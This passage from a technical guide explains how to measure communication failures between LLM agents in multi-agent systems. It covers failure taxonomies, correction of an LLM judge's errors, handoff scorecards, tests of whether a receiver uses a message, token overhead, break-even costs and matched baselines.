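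The boundaries between modes are not always clear. In one trace, an agent that operates a phone app knows the username format the login requires. It doesn't tell the supervisor agent, the supervisor doesn't ask, and the login fails repeatedly until the task fails. MAST gives this as its example of information withholding, but the supervisor's failure to ask also fits the definition of another mode. Whoever writes the definitions has to decide whether this is one failure or two. Otherwise, the count will depend on who labels the transcript.

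Two other examples in the paper describe nearly the same event but have different labels. In both, an agent searching through code works out a possible fix and does not tell the planning agent. The paper labels one as information withholding and the other as a reasoning-action mismatch. Some of the 13.2% for mismatches is therefore probably withheld information. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that an automated judge may confuse failure modes with similar symptoms.

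Omissions are also hard to locate. Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the step where each labelled failure first appeared. It found a step for 82% of all failures but only 57% of cases of withheld information, perhaps because no line in the transcript contains the missing message. People and model judges looking for omissions need to see the sender's context as well as its messages, because the context shows what it could have sent.

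Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, checked what the inter-agent label contains in practice. They set aside 258 traces from a mathematics setup in which the "partner" only runs code and so has no knowledge or intentions to misjudge. Among 242 other traces with the label, they looked for cases that met four conditions:

- another agent had an identifiable role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge;
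- the acting agent failed to take it into account;
- the trace showed what a better action would have been;
- the case could become a test question with a clear answer.

Only 39 traces (16%) met all four conditions. That probably underestimates the share with real miscommunication, because the last condition matters for building a benchmark but not for counting miscommunication. The share also varied by model. In the MetaGPT framework, 28 of 53 traces with GPT-4o qualified, but none of 86 with CodeLlama did.

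The two researchers agreed on 17 of the 18 traces in a pilot sample, a kappa of 0.92. Eight of those traces came from the mathematics setup, which their rules exclude almost automatically, so agreement on the difficult cases is less certain than the kappa implies.

The first two of these conditions are a better starting point for counting miscommunication than MAST's whole category. A usable definition also needs a unit, such as one handoff or one run, and an example of the closest case that does not count. In the vaccine delivery, a booking agent that reserves a freezer because nobody mentioned the ban on freezing would count. If the agent read the ban and reserved a freezer anyway, it might have ignored the message or reasoned badly, and the definition should specify how to label that case.

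### From a label to a fix

Labels can also suggest what to change. Cemri and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. They changed the roles so that only the more senior agent could end a conversation. Success on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the same model.

There were only 32 tasks, so the gain amounts to three more successes, which could easily be chance. The same revision also told the testing agent to look for edge cases, and that instruction may have caused the gain instead of the new rule. The case shows how labels can help a developer find something to try, but it is weak evidence that the new rule worked.

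Cemri and colleagues also argue that communication protocols are often not enough to fix inter-agent failures, because these failures occur even when agents in one framework talk in ordinary language. This is plausible for standards that only specify the message format. But neither of their case studies compared protocols, and in the experiments on split information, the protocols that made agents state their facts or re-derive an answer helped.

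### Errors in successful runs

A transcript of a failed run usually contains something that looks like the cause. Pitre and colleagues tested how far to trust that impression. Their October 2026 taxonomy covers debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds. They built it from 3,211 failed debates and used language models for most of the labelling.

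To check the labels, annotators described in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates before they had seen the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels. This tests whether the definitions cover the errors people notice, which measuring agreement between annotators who share a fixed list cannot do.

The researchers then labelled 500 debates that had reached the right answer, and 91.2% of these also contained at least one error. The presence of an error in a failed run therefore does not show that it caused the failure. Some errors were much more common in failed debates, however:

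| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% | 7.5 |
| Coordination (all kinds) | 14% | 53% | 3.6 |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% | 3.5 |
| Recovery (all kinds) | 37% | 94% | 2.6 |
| Consensus (all kinds) | 51% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Communication | 35% | 18% | 0.5 |

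Recovery errors are failures to correct a mistake after someone has disagreed or offered a correction. In persistent wrong framing, for example, the agents keep to a mistaken interpretation after someone has offered a better one. On these figures, successful groups made as many reasoning mistakes as failed groups but corrected more of them.

The last row shows that communication errors were about twice as common in successful debates as in failed ones. Miscommunication is unlikely to have helped, and Pitre and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in labelling. The instructions for the failed debates presupposed a failure. Those for the successful debates did not reveal the outcome and covered any error the transcript supported, which produced more labels for minor problems. The researchers therefore interpret only the large gaps in the table, but the difference in instructions could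 have affected those too. Some definitions also partly include the outcome, since a group that fails to recover the better-supported answer will usually end up wrong.

Another part of the study gives more reason for doubt. To train an early-warning system, the researchers collected 152 pairs of debates. Both debates in a pair were on the same question, but one ended with a right answer and the other with a wrong one. A single language model labelled all 304 debates for premature consensus and two kinds of recovery error, without knowing which answers were right. All three were about equally common whether the answer was right or wrong.

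Premature consensus had a ratio of 3.5 in the first comparison, so most of that gap disappeared. Hiding the outcome may be only part of the reason, because matching the questions also removed differences in difficulty and the definitions had changed somewhat. The labels were noisy too, with a kappa of only 0.62 between two runs on premature consensus, but that much noise would not normally hide a ratio of 3.5. The ratios in the table are therefore better treated as leads to investigate than as effects of each error.

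Cemri and colleagues made a smaller comparison of this kind. They describe information withholding as a critical failure because it appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. Their percentages are consistent with one case among 20 failed ChatDev runs and one among 18 failed MetaGPT runs, far too few to support the claim.

The rates in debates also don't apply to handoffs. Debating agents usually have little private information, so it is not surprising that Pitre and colleagues found poor information sharing in only 29 of the failed debates. A one-way handoff can fail because of a single missing fact, and it involves no group that could agree too early.

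The control does carry over to a protocol test, where the same judge should label successful and failed runs with the same instructions and without seeing the outcome. Ideally, the arm each transcript came from would also be hidden from the judge, but this is often impossible because the protocol is visible in the messages.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss a failure or report one that didn't happen. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of real failures that it reports, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of failure-free cases in which it correctly reports nothing. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge will on average report a rate of

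*p* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − θ).

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). It treats the human labels as correct, so any mistakes the labellers share remain in the result.

MAST's pooled figures imply a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of about 0.97. Suppose a judge with those values reports failures in 20% of runs without a protocol and 12% with it. The corrected rates are

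(0.20 − 0.03) / 0.74 = 23% and (0.12 − 0.03) / 0.74 = 12%.

The reported difference was 8 points and the corrected one is about 11. If the judge is equally accurate in both arms, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 0.74 here. The judge's errors then make a protocol's effect look smaller than it is, but on average they cannot produce an apparent effect where none exists or reverse the direction of a real one.

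Comparing only the totals would not reveal these mistakes. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) searched for problem reports that concerned multi-agent systems. Two of them labelled 500 reports independently, with a kappa of 0.82, and the team settled on 102 as relevant. The model DeepSeek-R1 flagged a similar number, 110, but 48 of its labels differed from the team's. It missed 20 relevant reports and wrongly flagged 28 others.

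The model missed reports whose relevance was clear only from context, and the reports it wrongly flagged often contained typical multi-agent vocabulary. These were problem reports, not agent transcripts, but a judge that made the same kinds of mistakes on transcripts would find failures more easily in some kinds of message than in others.

### Calibrating in each arm

A coordination protocol changes the text that the judge reads, so the judge's accuracy may well differ between arms. In the vaccine example, an "8" with no unit gives the judge almost no sign of a misunderstanding. The mismatch is much easier to see if a structured format puts the same number in a field called `max_temp_celsius` and the receiver then books a freezer in Fahrenheit.

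Suppose the structured format raises the judge's sensitivity from 0.77 to 0.90 but prevents no failures, so that the true rate is 20% in both arms. The judge will report

0.77 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 17.8%

in the arm without the format and

0.90 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 20.4%

in the arm with it. The format seems to have caused failures when it only made them easier to see. Even if it had reduced the true rate to 17%, the judge would still have reported about 17.8%, and the improvement would have been invisible.

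Judging errors can also make the protocol look better than it is. If agents switch to terse codes that lower the judge's sensitivity to 0.60, a true failure rate of 20% appears as 14.4%. A team might then adopt the codes because they seem to prevent failures, even though they only make failures harder for the judge to detect.

The judge therefore needs a separate calibration in each arm. People label a random sample of transcripts from each arm. The tester then calculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity for that arm and uses them to correct the arm's reported rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing models, where reusing one calibration relies on a "judge-invariance assumption".

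Published work doesn't always meet this standard. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these error rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, but the calibration set included no such comparisons. The researchers call the assumption that the error rates transfer plausible but untested. Their final intervals do include the uncertainty of the calibration, which a protocol test should do too.

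Most of the labelling effort goes into finding enough real failures, because the judge's sensitivity can be measured only on those. If 5% of runs fail, a random sample of 100 transcripts will contain about five. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to allocate the calibration labels to narrow the final interval. A tester can also plant the same known mismatches in both arms and count how many the judge finds. Planted failures may be easier to notice than natural ones, so this method works better for comparing the arms than for estimating the true rate in either.

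The calibration also has to use the same unit as the count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of agents handling customer transactions had a sensitivity (recall) of only about 0.2. That figure was for patterns of failure, but the judge's reported rate was for single turns, so the paper presents its corrected rates only as rough illustrations. MAST's 0.77 has a similar limit because it is an average over 14 modes, and the judge's sensitivity to withheld information alone could be much lower.

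No formula can reliably correct the failure rate reported by a very poor judge. As *Se* + *Sp* − 1 approaches zero, small errors in the reported rate become much larger errors in the corrected one. With a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.8, a one-point change in the reported rate changes the corrected rate by ten points. If the judge reports no failures, as it did for one batch in *Catching One in Five*, the true rate could still be substantial, and only human labels can show whether it is.

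## Choosing measures of failure and overhead

Even a perfectly accurate judge needs a definition of what to count. Requiring agents to restate their orders should catch misread messages, while requiring them to list all their facts should prevent omissions, so the tester should count these failures separately. The tester also has to weigh any reduction in failures against the protocol's overhead.

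### A scorecard for a handoff

The scorecard below follows information from the sender's context to the final action.

| Question | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sender send what was needed? | Handoffs whose artifact contains the needed information | Handoffs at which the sender had information that the receiver needed and lacked |
| Did it keep its meaning? | Handoffs at which the receiver's reading matches what the sender meant | Handoffs at which the sender sent the needed information |
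| Did the receiver use it? | Handoffs at which the receiver's action depended on the information | Handoffs at which the information arrived with its meaning intact |
| Did either agent notice a problem? | Handoffs at which an agent questioned the gap or misreading before the receiver acted | Handoffs at which information was missing or misread |
| Did the agents repair it? | Handoffs at which the receiver had the right information before acting | Handoffs at which an agent noticed a problem |
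| Was the endpoint right? | Runs with a correct final action or answer | All runs |

If a handoff should convey several facts, the tester can score each fact as a separate handoff. In the vaccine delivery, the purchasing agent sent three of the four facts that the booking agent needed, and the booking agent misread all three. The ratio for use has a denominator of zero because no fact arrived intact, so the tester should leave it blank instead of recording a failure. Neither agent noticed the missing fact or any of the three misreadings.

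A transcript often doesn't show how the receiver read a message. If a message gives a temperature without a unit, for example, the tester can copy the receiver just before it acts and ask the copy to state the temperature with its unit. The question should go only to the copy, because it might alert the real receiver to the ambiguity.

Missing information is also hard to define when different facts can lead to the same answer. Chu and Shen listed sets of facts that were enough to answer each of their questions, but acknowledge that the lists were not exhaustive. A message may therefore lack a listed fact and still be enough to answer the question.

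When an agent fails to notice a problem, it leaves little trace. In the divided puzzles of Sun and colleagues, when a conversation failed because no agent asked a necessary question, each message looked fine on its own. The denominator for the rate of noticing must therefore be the number of known problems, not the number of questions agents asked.

### Counting only where a failure could occur

A protocol can lower the failure rate per message just by adding messages. Suppose agents misread 10 of 100 messages, and a protocol then adds a separate acknowledgement message for each one. If agents still misread only the same 10, the rate drops from 10% to 5% although nothing has improved. The denominator should be the number of handoffs at which the failure could have occurred.

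Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose their denominator this way in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, a study of how often another agent's message makes a receiver abandon a right answer. The receivers had good evidence of their own and saw either the message or a neutral placeholder. Across five models and five benchmarks, the message turned 297 right answers into wrong ones. This can only happen on items that the receiver would otherwise get right, so the researchers divided by the 2,667 items it had answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the message, which gives a rate of 11.1%. Dividing by all 3,750 items would have given 7.9%, and harder questions would have lowered that rate further even if the receivers were just as easily misled.

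A rate calculated over the right set of tasks can still mislead if it counts the wrong runs. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on faulty requests from simulated users. Its safety score sensibly covers only tasks that involve a high-risk tool, but it counts a run as safe if the agent never uses the tool. An agent that gave up immediately would score 100%, so the safety score needs to appear beside the success rate.

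A protocol can also change which handoffs a ratio covers. Suppose 100 handoffs each require one fact. Without a protocol, 60 facts arrive intact and the receiver uses 54 of them, or 90%. With the protocol, 90 arrive intact and the receiver uses 75, or 83%. The percentage used has fallen, perhaps because the extra facts were harder to apply, yet 21 more handoffs have succeeded. The ratios help to locate failures within one arm, but to compare arms, the tester should use the number of successes out of the same 100 handoffs.

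Unreadable outputs belong in the denominator too. Chu and Shen kept them in their results with a fixed, heavy penalty. If a tester excluded them, a strict message format could appear to improve accuracy by making the difficult cases unreadable.

### Testing whether the receiver used a message

To find out whether a receiver used a message, a tester can change or remove it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the receiver's action changes.

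The reason for this test comes from research on agents that learn their own signals by trial and error. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes what the other agent does.

Researchers trained pairs of agents on small games in which the agents exchanged signals before acting. The signals predicted the sender's own next action, which looked like communication. The researchers then replaced every signal with a random one before the partner saw it, so the original signals could not influence the partner. In the smallest games, their measure of the relationship between signal and action was 0.198 with scrambling and 0.202 without it. The relationship had arisen because one neural network produced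 both the signals and the actions, and the measure fell to 0.028 when each had its own network.

A direct test of whether the partner was listening confirmed this. Changing the signal had almost no effect on the partner's choice in 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest.

Lowe and colleagues also warn against removing the channel to test whether a receiver uses the messages it gets. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a receiver may fail without its usual message even if that message contained nothing useful. Replacing the message with an irrelevant one of the same form avoids much of this problem.

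Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted the approach to language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. They gave the receiver no message, the real message, a message that the sender had produced for a different problem, or one that the receiver had produced for itself with similar computation. If *U* is accuracy, then

*U*(real) − *U*(none) = [*U*(other problem) − *U*(none)] + [*U*(real) − *U*(other problem)].

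The left bracket measures the effect of getting any message at all, and the right bracket measures the effect of its content. On school arithmetic, a message about another problem lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 6.17 points, and the relevant content recovered 5.17. The net loss was only 1.00 point, which could look as if the model had ignored the messages. On competition mathematics, messages raised accuracy by 15.00 points, but messages about a different problem still raised it by 8.33.

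Relevant content doesn't always require a second agent. On the arithmetic problems, the receiver did no better with the real message than with one it had made for itself. Each test used at most 100 problems, so the individual figures are rough.

Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They reversed a message's conclusion but kept its citations and step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell when the reversal made a right conclusion wrong and rose when it made a wrong one right, which shows that the receivers were using the conclusions.

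A receiver may also change its answer by chance when it tries again. To allow for this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retry database questions with or without the message. With the message, 17 right answers became wrong, compared with 2 without it.

Even a reliable change in the answer doesn't prove that the message's content mattered. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, gave receivers multiple-choice questions either with the options moved by one place or with a message written for another question. They then scored a question as correct if any version of the receiver answered it correctly. When they matched the number of changed answers, these irrelevant inputs reproduced a median of 76% of the gain from real messages.

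*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates format from content in another way. It replays decisions from recorded games with the partner's real message, no message, unrelated text, or unrelated text formatted like a partner's message. Because the history is fixed, a changed reply in one round cannot affect later rounds.

The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a changed answer. In one test by Li, Yang and colleagues, removing the message changed about 1% of the answers under their own rule for reading them, but 5.2% under another rule that rejected answers giving an option's letter followed by its text.

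Using a message is desirable only if the message is right. Copying a sender's mistake is not miscommunication, but a protocol that makes receivers trust messages more could lead them to copy more mistakes. The tester should therefore count copied mistakes separately.

### Measures that can mislead

Exchanging many messages is weak evidence that agents understand each other. *DPBench* (2026) tests agents that claim shared resources at the same time and can deadlock, each waiting for another to release a resource. Without discussion, 90% of runs deadlocked. With one round of messages the rate was 86.7%, a difference that chance could explain, but three rounds reduced it to zero.

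Similarity scores compare wording, and a small change in wording can reverse the meaning. Gong and colleagues' reversed messages shared 60% to 73% of their tokens with the originals. In the vaccine delivery, "below 8 °C" and "below 8 °F" differ by one letter, while a correct paraphrase such as "refrigerate, but do not freeze" shares almost no words with the original.

Agreement between agents can increase while accuracy falls. Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases in which a receiver abandoned a right answer after reading a message. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver adopted the sender's wrong answer, so a measure of agreement would have counted these errors as successes.

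Agreement is still useful for checking whether a change affects a system's answers. Li, Yang and colleagues used it to find messages that a system could skip, because comparing two answers doesn't require knowing which is right. However, with every channel of internal states that passed their test, the receiver was less accurate than it was alone. In one case, it got 617 of 742 questions right alone and 598 with the messages. The high agreement showed only that the messages rarely changed an answer.

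### What a protocol uses

A protocol's overhead includes tokens, calls, time, money and any new failures it causes. A tester should record each of these separately because a protocol can reduce one and increase another.

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the price of a model call as

*C* = *p*<sub>r</sub>*R* + *p*<sub>w</sub>*W* + *p*<sub>u</sub>*U* + *p*<sub>o</sub>*O*.

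Here *R* is the number of input tokens the provider has already cached, *W* is the number of new input tokens it caches for later calls, *U* is the number of new input tokens it doesn't cache, and *O* is the number of output tokens. Each *p* is the price of one token of that kind. The price of a run is the sum over all its calls.

A message usually accounts for more tokens than it contains, because a model keeps no memory between calls and the software sends the whole context again each time. A 200-token restatement that stays in the context for 30 more calls adds 200 output tokens and 6,000 input tokens, although cached input is cheaper. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) gives an example in which five agents each receive an 8,192-token plan at each of 50 steps, which takes about two million tokens. In the paper's simulations, resending a document only when it had changed and an agent needed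 it saved 84% to 95% of the tokens. Two teams could therefore follow the same coordination rules and use very different numbers of tokens.

As in the lookup task, the tokens that pass between agents are only part of the total. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that removing connections between agents reduces the number of tokens passed, but the total goes up if the remaining agents get longer prompts.

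The number of calls is also a poor measure of price. According to *Learning to Ask* (2026), the length of a reasoning model's output varies greatly with the difficulty of the problem and the method, so two calls can have very different prices. The number of calls matters more for delay. *Agent Capsules* (2026) notes that each call has a fixed wait for the network, the queue and the reading of the prompt before the model starts to write. The tester should measure elapsed time for the whole run, because agents that work in parallel finish in less time than their calls take in total.

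Messages can also change how much the receiver writes. In logs from *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), receiving a full text message increased the average prompt for medical questions from 912 to 1,438 tokens and the average answer from 885 to 979. For science questions, the prompt grew from 710 to 1,196 tokens, but the answer shrank from 808 to 760. These averages come from logs, not a controlled timing test, but they are a reason to measure total token use directly instead of adding the message's length to the total from a run without messages. The same logs recorded a size of zero for messages that certainly contained data, so a logged zero may only mean that nobody measured the overhead.

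Measures of overhead should include failed runs as well. Bao and colleagues define their main efficiency measure as the average number of exchanges in successful runs. On tasks with files and databases, they report that agents given clear instructions averaged 4.84 exchanges when they succeeded and 5.80 when they failed, so the measure would understate the average across all runs.

### Failures that the protocol causes

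New failures need their own denominators:

- valid messages that the protocol rejects, out of all valid messages;
- questions about messages that were already clear and complete, out of all such messages;
- runs that stall, out of all runs.

*DRIFT-BENCH* shows clearly that a protocol can do harm. Letting agents ask the simulated user questions improved their results on tasks with files and databases. When a request had missing or wrong values, success rose by 11 to 24 points, depending on the model. But on tasks that used outside services, asking questions lowered success, by about 25 points for ambiguously worded requests. Some agents stopped following the strict format for tool calls once they had begun asking questions. Others mistook a technical error for an unclear request and gave up.

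*TraceFix* (2026) found potential stalls in coordination rules written by language models. The rules for 18 of 48 tasks needed repair before they passed a formal check. In six of the faults, a coordinating agent could finish while another agent was still retrying a failed step, leaving no one to receive the retry's message. A designer can find this kind of fault before running any agents.

### Cost per failure avoided

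Let *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> be the average number of failures per handoff without and with the protocol, and *C*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub> the average costs. The failures in *f*<sub>1</sub> include any that the protocol causes. The extra cost per failure avoided is

(*C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>0</sub>) / (*f*<sub>0</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>).

The overhead per prevented failure is the overhead a protocol adds per task divided by the reduction in the failure rate. The tester can calculate this ratio in dollars, seconds or tokens. In dollars, a protocol that prevents failures is worth using if the ratio is less than the cost of one failure. If the protocol adds overhead without reducing failures, the tester doesn't need the ratio. If it reduces failures only slightly, a small error in either failure rate can change the ratio enormously, so the tester should also report the differences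 in overhead and failure rate separately.

This ratio depends on how common mismatches are in the test. If a tester plants one in every second handoff, a protocol will have far more failures to prevent than in a team whose agents rarely misunderstand each other.

### The break-even share of mismatches

To allow for this, let *m* be the share of real handoffs with a mismatch. Suppose the protocol avoids an average of *a* failures per matched handoff and *b* per mismatched one, costs *c* extra per handoff, and a failure costs *F*. It pays when

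(*a*(1 − *m*) + *bm*)*F* > *c*.

If *b* is greater than *a*, solving for *m* gives the break-even share

*m*\* = (*c*/*F* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

The protocol is worth using if the actual share is above *m*\*. If the protocol has no effect on matched handoffs, *a* is zero and the break-even share is *c*/(*bF*). The rule for checking a doubtful message in Cat & Dog is a special case where *b* is 1, because the check always settles the meaning.

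If a protocol causes *h* failures per matched handoff, *a* is negative and the break-even share is (*c*/*F* + *h*)/(*b* + *h*). Even if tokens and time were free, the protocol would be worth using only if more than *h*/(*b* + *h*) of handoffs had a mismatch.

If *m*\* is above 1, the protocol's benefit can't exceed its overhead at any rate of mismatch. If *m*\* is below 0, the benefit exceeds the overhead even when there are no mismatches, which suggests that the benefit comes from something else, such as extra reasoning. Giving both arms the same budget can test this.

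The tester can estimate *a* and *b* from planted matches and mismatches, but *m* has to come from a labelled sample of real handoffs, because the tester chose the share of mismatches among the planted cases. *F* should be the average cost of the failures that the protocol prevents. If the protocol mostly catches misplaced commas, using the cost of a ruined vaccine delivery would greatly overstate its value.

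Gong and colleagues calculated a similar break-even point for a filter that removes messages it classifies as wrong. On database questions, removing wrong messages raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while removing right ones lowered it by 20.7. On a set of reading questions, the gain was 1.7 points and the loss 25.4. The filter would therefore help only if at least 66% of the messages it removed from the database questions were wrong, or 94% for the reading questions. Only 61% of all the database messages were wrong, so removing every one would have done slightly more harm than good.

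A team can also run a protocol only on handoffs that a test flags as doubtful. If the test adds overhead *d* to every handoff and flags a share *s* of them, the average overhead per handoff is *d* + *sc* instead of *c*. The values of *a* and *b* must then describe the test and protocol together, including the mismatches that the test misses.

Li, Yang and colleagues applied this to skipping messages. Their system spent about 46 milliseconds checking the receiver's confidence on every question, and skipped the message when confidence was high. On one benchmark, this saved an average of 346 milliseconds per question with text messages. With internal states, which are quicker to produce, it saved only 8 milliseconds, and the uncertainty range included zero. The median question became slower in both cases, because most questions needed both the check and the message. The average is the right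 measure of total time, but most users would have waited longer.

In a team of three agents, the check skipped the verifier on 39.9% of 2,000 questions and kept 12.55 of the 12.80 points of accuracy that the verifier added. But it measured only the receiver's confidence, so it could not detect when a message would overturn a confident wrong answer. The booking agent in the vaccine delivery would probably have passed such a check, because it had no reason to doubt its reading of "8".

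## Designing a comparison that isolates the protocol

The break-even share depends on *a* and *b*, the failures that a protocol avoids on matched and mismatched handoffs. To measure them, a tester runs the team with and without the protocol and has to be sure that nothing else changed. In practice, something else usually does. Suppose the clinic and the warehouse introduce a rule that the booking agent must restate each order, and wrong bookings fall from 20% to 10%. The developers who introduced the rule may also have

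- given the booking agent the supplier's contract, so that it had more information;
- allowed it two more model calls, so that it did more computation;
- rewritten its prompt to warn it about units;
- switched it to a newer model.

Any of these could explain the improvement even if the restatement did nothing.

### More information

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, describe a team of agents as a network. Information enters it as a shared request, a document or the result of a tool call, the agents pass messages, and one of them takes the final decision. Let *E* be all the information that enters, *M* whatever reaches the deciding agent, and *R*, as before, the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve from given information. The agents make *M* out of *E*, perhaps with some randomness, so

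*R*(*M*) ≥ *R*(*E*).

A planner, critic or reviewer that adds no new evidence therefore can't reduce the best achievable loss below *R*(*E*). This limit applies to perfect reasoners, and Ao and colleagues acknowledge that a real model can improve by reasoning longer about the same evidence.

A tester who changes the design and the information together can't separate their effects. If *S* is the success rate, then

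*S*(new design, more information) − *S*(old design, less information) = [*S*(new, more) − *S*(old, more)] + [*S*(old, more) − *S*(old, less)].

If a new protocol changes the design and also gives agents extra information, comparing it with the old protocol measures only the combined effect. Separating the two effects requires a third version that combines the old design with the extra information. The difference between the new protocol and this third version is the effect of the design, and the difference between the third version and the old protocol is the effect of the information.

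An experiment by Ao and colleagues shows why the third version matters. On eight scheduling tasks, a planner that had only short reports from specialists made five correct decisions. Adding a reviewer with the same reports left the score at five, while adding one that could open the specialists' full records raised it to eight. Someone who compared only the planner with the better-informed reviewer would have credited reviewing with a gain that came from the records. Eight tasks is a tiny sample, but Ao and colleagues also calculated that every decision made from the reports alone was the best one those reports allowed.

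Unequal access to tools can make a comparison misleading in the same way. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared models that delegated questions to other agents with models that did not. Delegating gave no consistent gain in accuracy. When a question needed knowledge the delegating model lacked, delegation could lower accuracy substantially, and the same model did much better when it used the tools itself. A baseline without tools could have hidden this, because the tools' contribution would have looked like a benefit of delegation.

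### An attempt to hold information fixed

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to meet this objection. (They call the objection a non-identifiability theorem, but in the original source it is a remark that follows from a theorem.) They had teams of Claude Opus 4.6 agents forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All the questions were settled after the model's training data ended. The five types of team had the same tools, the same prompt template apart from role instructions, and the same limit on the length of each reply. None could search the web.

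The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.

| Team | How it works | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Three stages in a fixed order | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Ensemble | Three agents forecast separately and a program combines the results | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator | A planner consults three specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
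| Debate | Three agents criticise each other and revise | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | 15,113 |

None of the ten differences between pairs of teams was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No team scored better than the market's own price (0.152), which the agents could see.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe their control of computation inconsistently. In the introduction, and again when they define the information that all teams share, they write that they held the token budget for each question constant. In the abstract and the statement of method, they write that they deliberately let total computation vary. The token counts fit only the second description, since the pipeline used more than three times as many tokens as the ensemble. They also report that no team reached a safety limit of 12,000 tokens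 per question, although every team averaged more than that. Both reports can be right only if the limit and the averages count tokens differently.

Letting computation vary is defensible because, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue, an equal budget would cut some designs short and pad others, and because a team choosing what to deploy may only need each design's accuracy and price. But it means the study can't show whether a design did better because of how the agents communicated or because they processed more text. The study also didn't include a single agent answering alone or test other wordings of the role instructions.

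### More computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, offers a way to reason about unequal computation. The name stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. The tester records six resources for each system:

- tokens spent on reasoning;
- total tokens;
- money;
- elapsed time;
- the number of independent attempts;
- calls to outside tools and checkers.

No comparison can equalise all six, so the tester declares which ones to match before seeing any results.

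How a single-agent baseline should be interpreted depends on how many tokens it used. Suppose a team of agents gets 80% of tasks right with 20,000 tokens. If a single agent gets 82% with 5,000 tokens, the team has no advantage to attribute to communication. If the single agent gets 75% with 5,000 tokens, the result is inconclusive, because it might have reached 82% with the team's budget. If it gets 75% with 25,000 tokens, the team's gain is real, but only over that baseline, since a better single-agent method might still match the team.

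In the prediction markets, this rule counts against the debate, which used more than twice as many tokens as the ensemble and scored slightly worse. The pipeline scored slightly better than the ensemble, but this doesn't count in its favor because the ensemble might have done as well if it had used 55,000 tokens. Both differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts baselines into four categories. The weakest is a single pass, in which one agent answers once. A sampled baseline combines several independent answers, usually by a vote. A matched baseline gets the same amount of a named resource as the team. A frontier shows a single agent's accuracy over a range of budgets.

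The choice of baseline can change the result. In an audit of nine published studies, multi-agent systems beat a single pass in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those advantages disappeared against a sampled baseline. Most of the 53 had been small enough to be noise, but 15 had looked significant under the audit's main assumptions. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so 53 in 123 is not an estimate for the whole literature.

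In one of the audited studies, by Choi, Zhu and Li, debate's advantage over a single agent disappears when debate is compared with a simple vote. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, one agent got 67.0% of answers right and five agents that debated got 71.5%. A vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they had read each other's, got 74.7%. The debate had already produced those first answers, so the vote used fewer resources, and its higher score rules out a benefit from the debate that followed.

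To give a single agent as many tokens as a debate, the tester needs to know how many independent attempts the debate would pay for. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, in which each agent reads only the others' latest messages, the number is

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. The first term covers the agents' own turns. The second covers reading, because from the second round onwards each of the *K* agents reads *K* − 1 messages. Five agents debating for three rounds, with *r* at 0.2, use as many tokens as 15 + 8 = 23 attempts. A vote among five answers would be a much smaller baseline than that, and beating it would not be enough to credit the debate.

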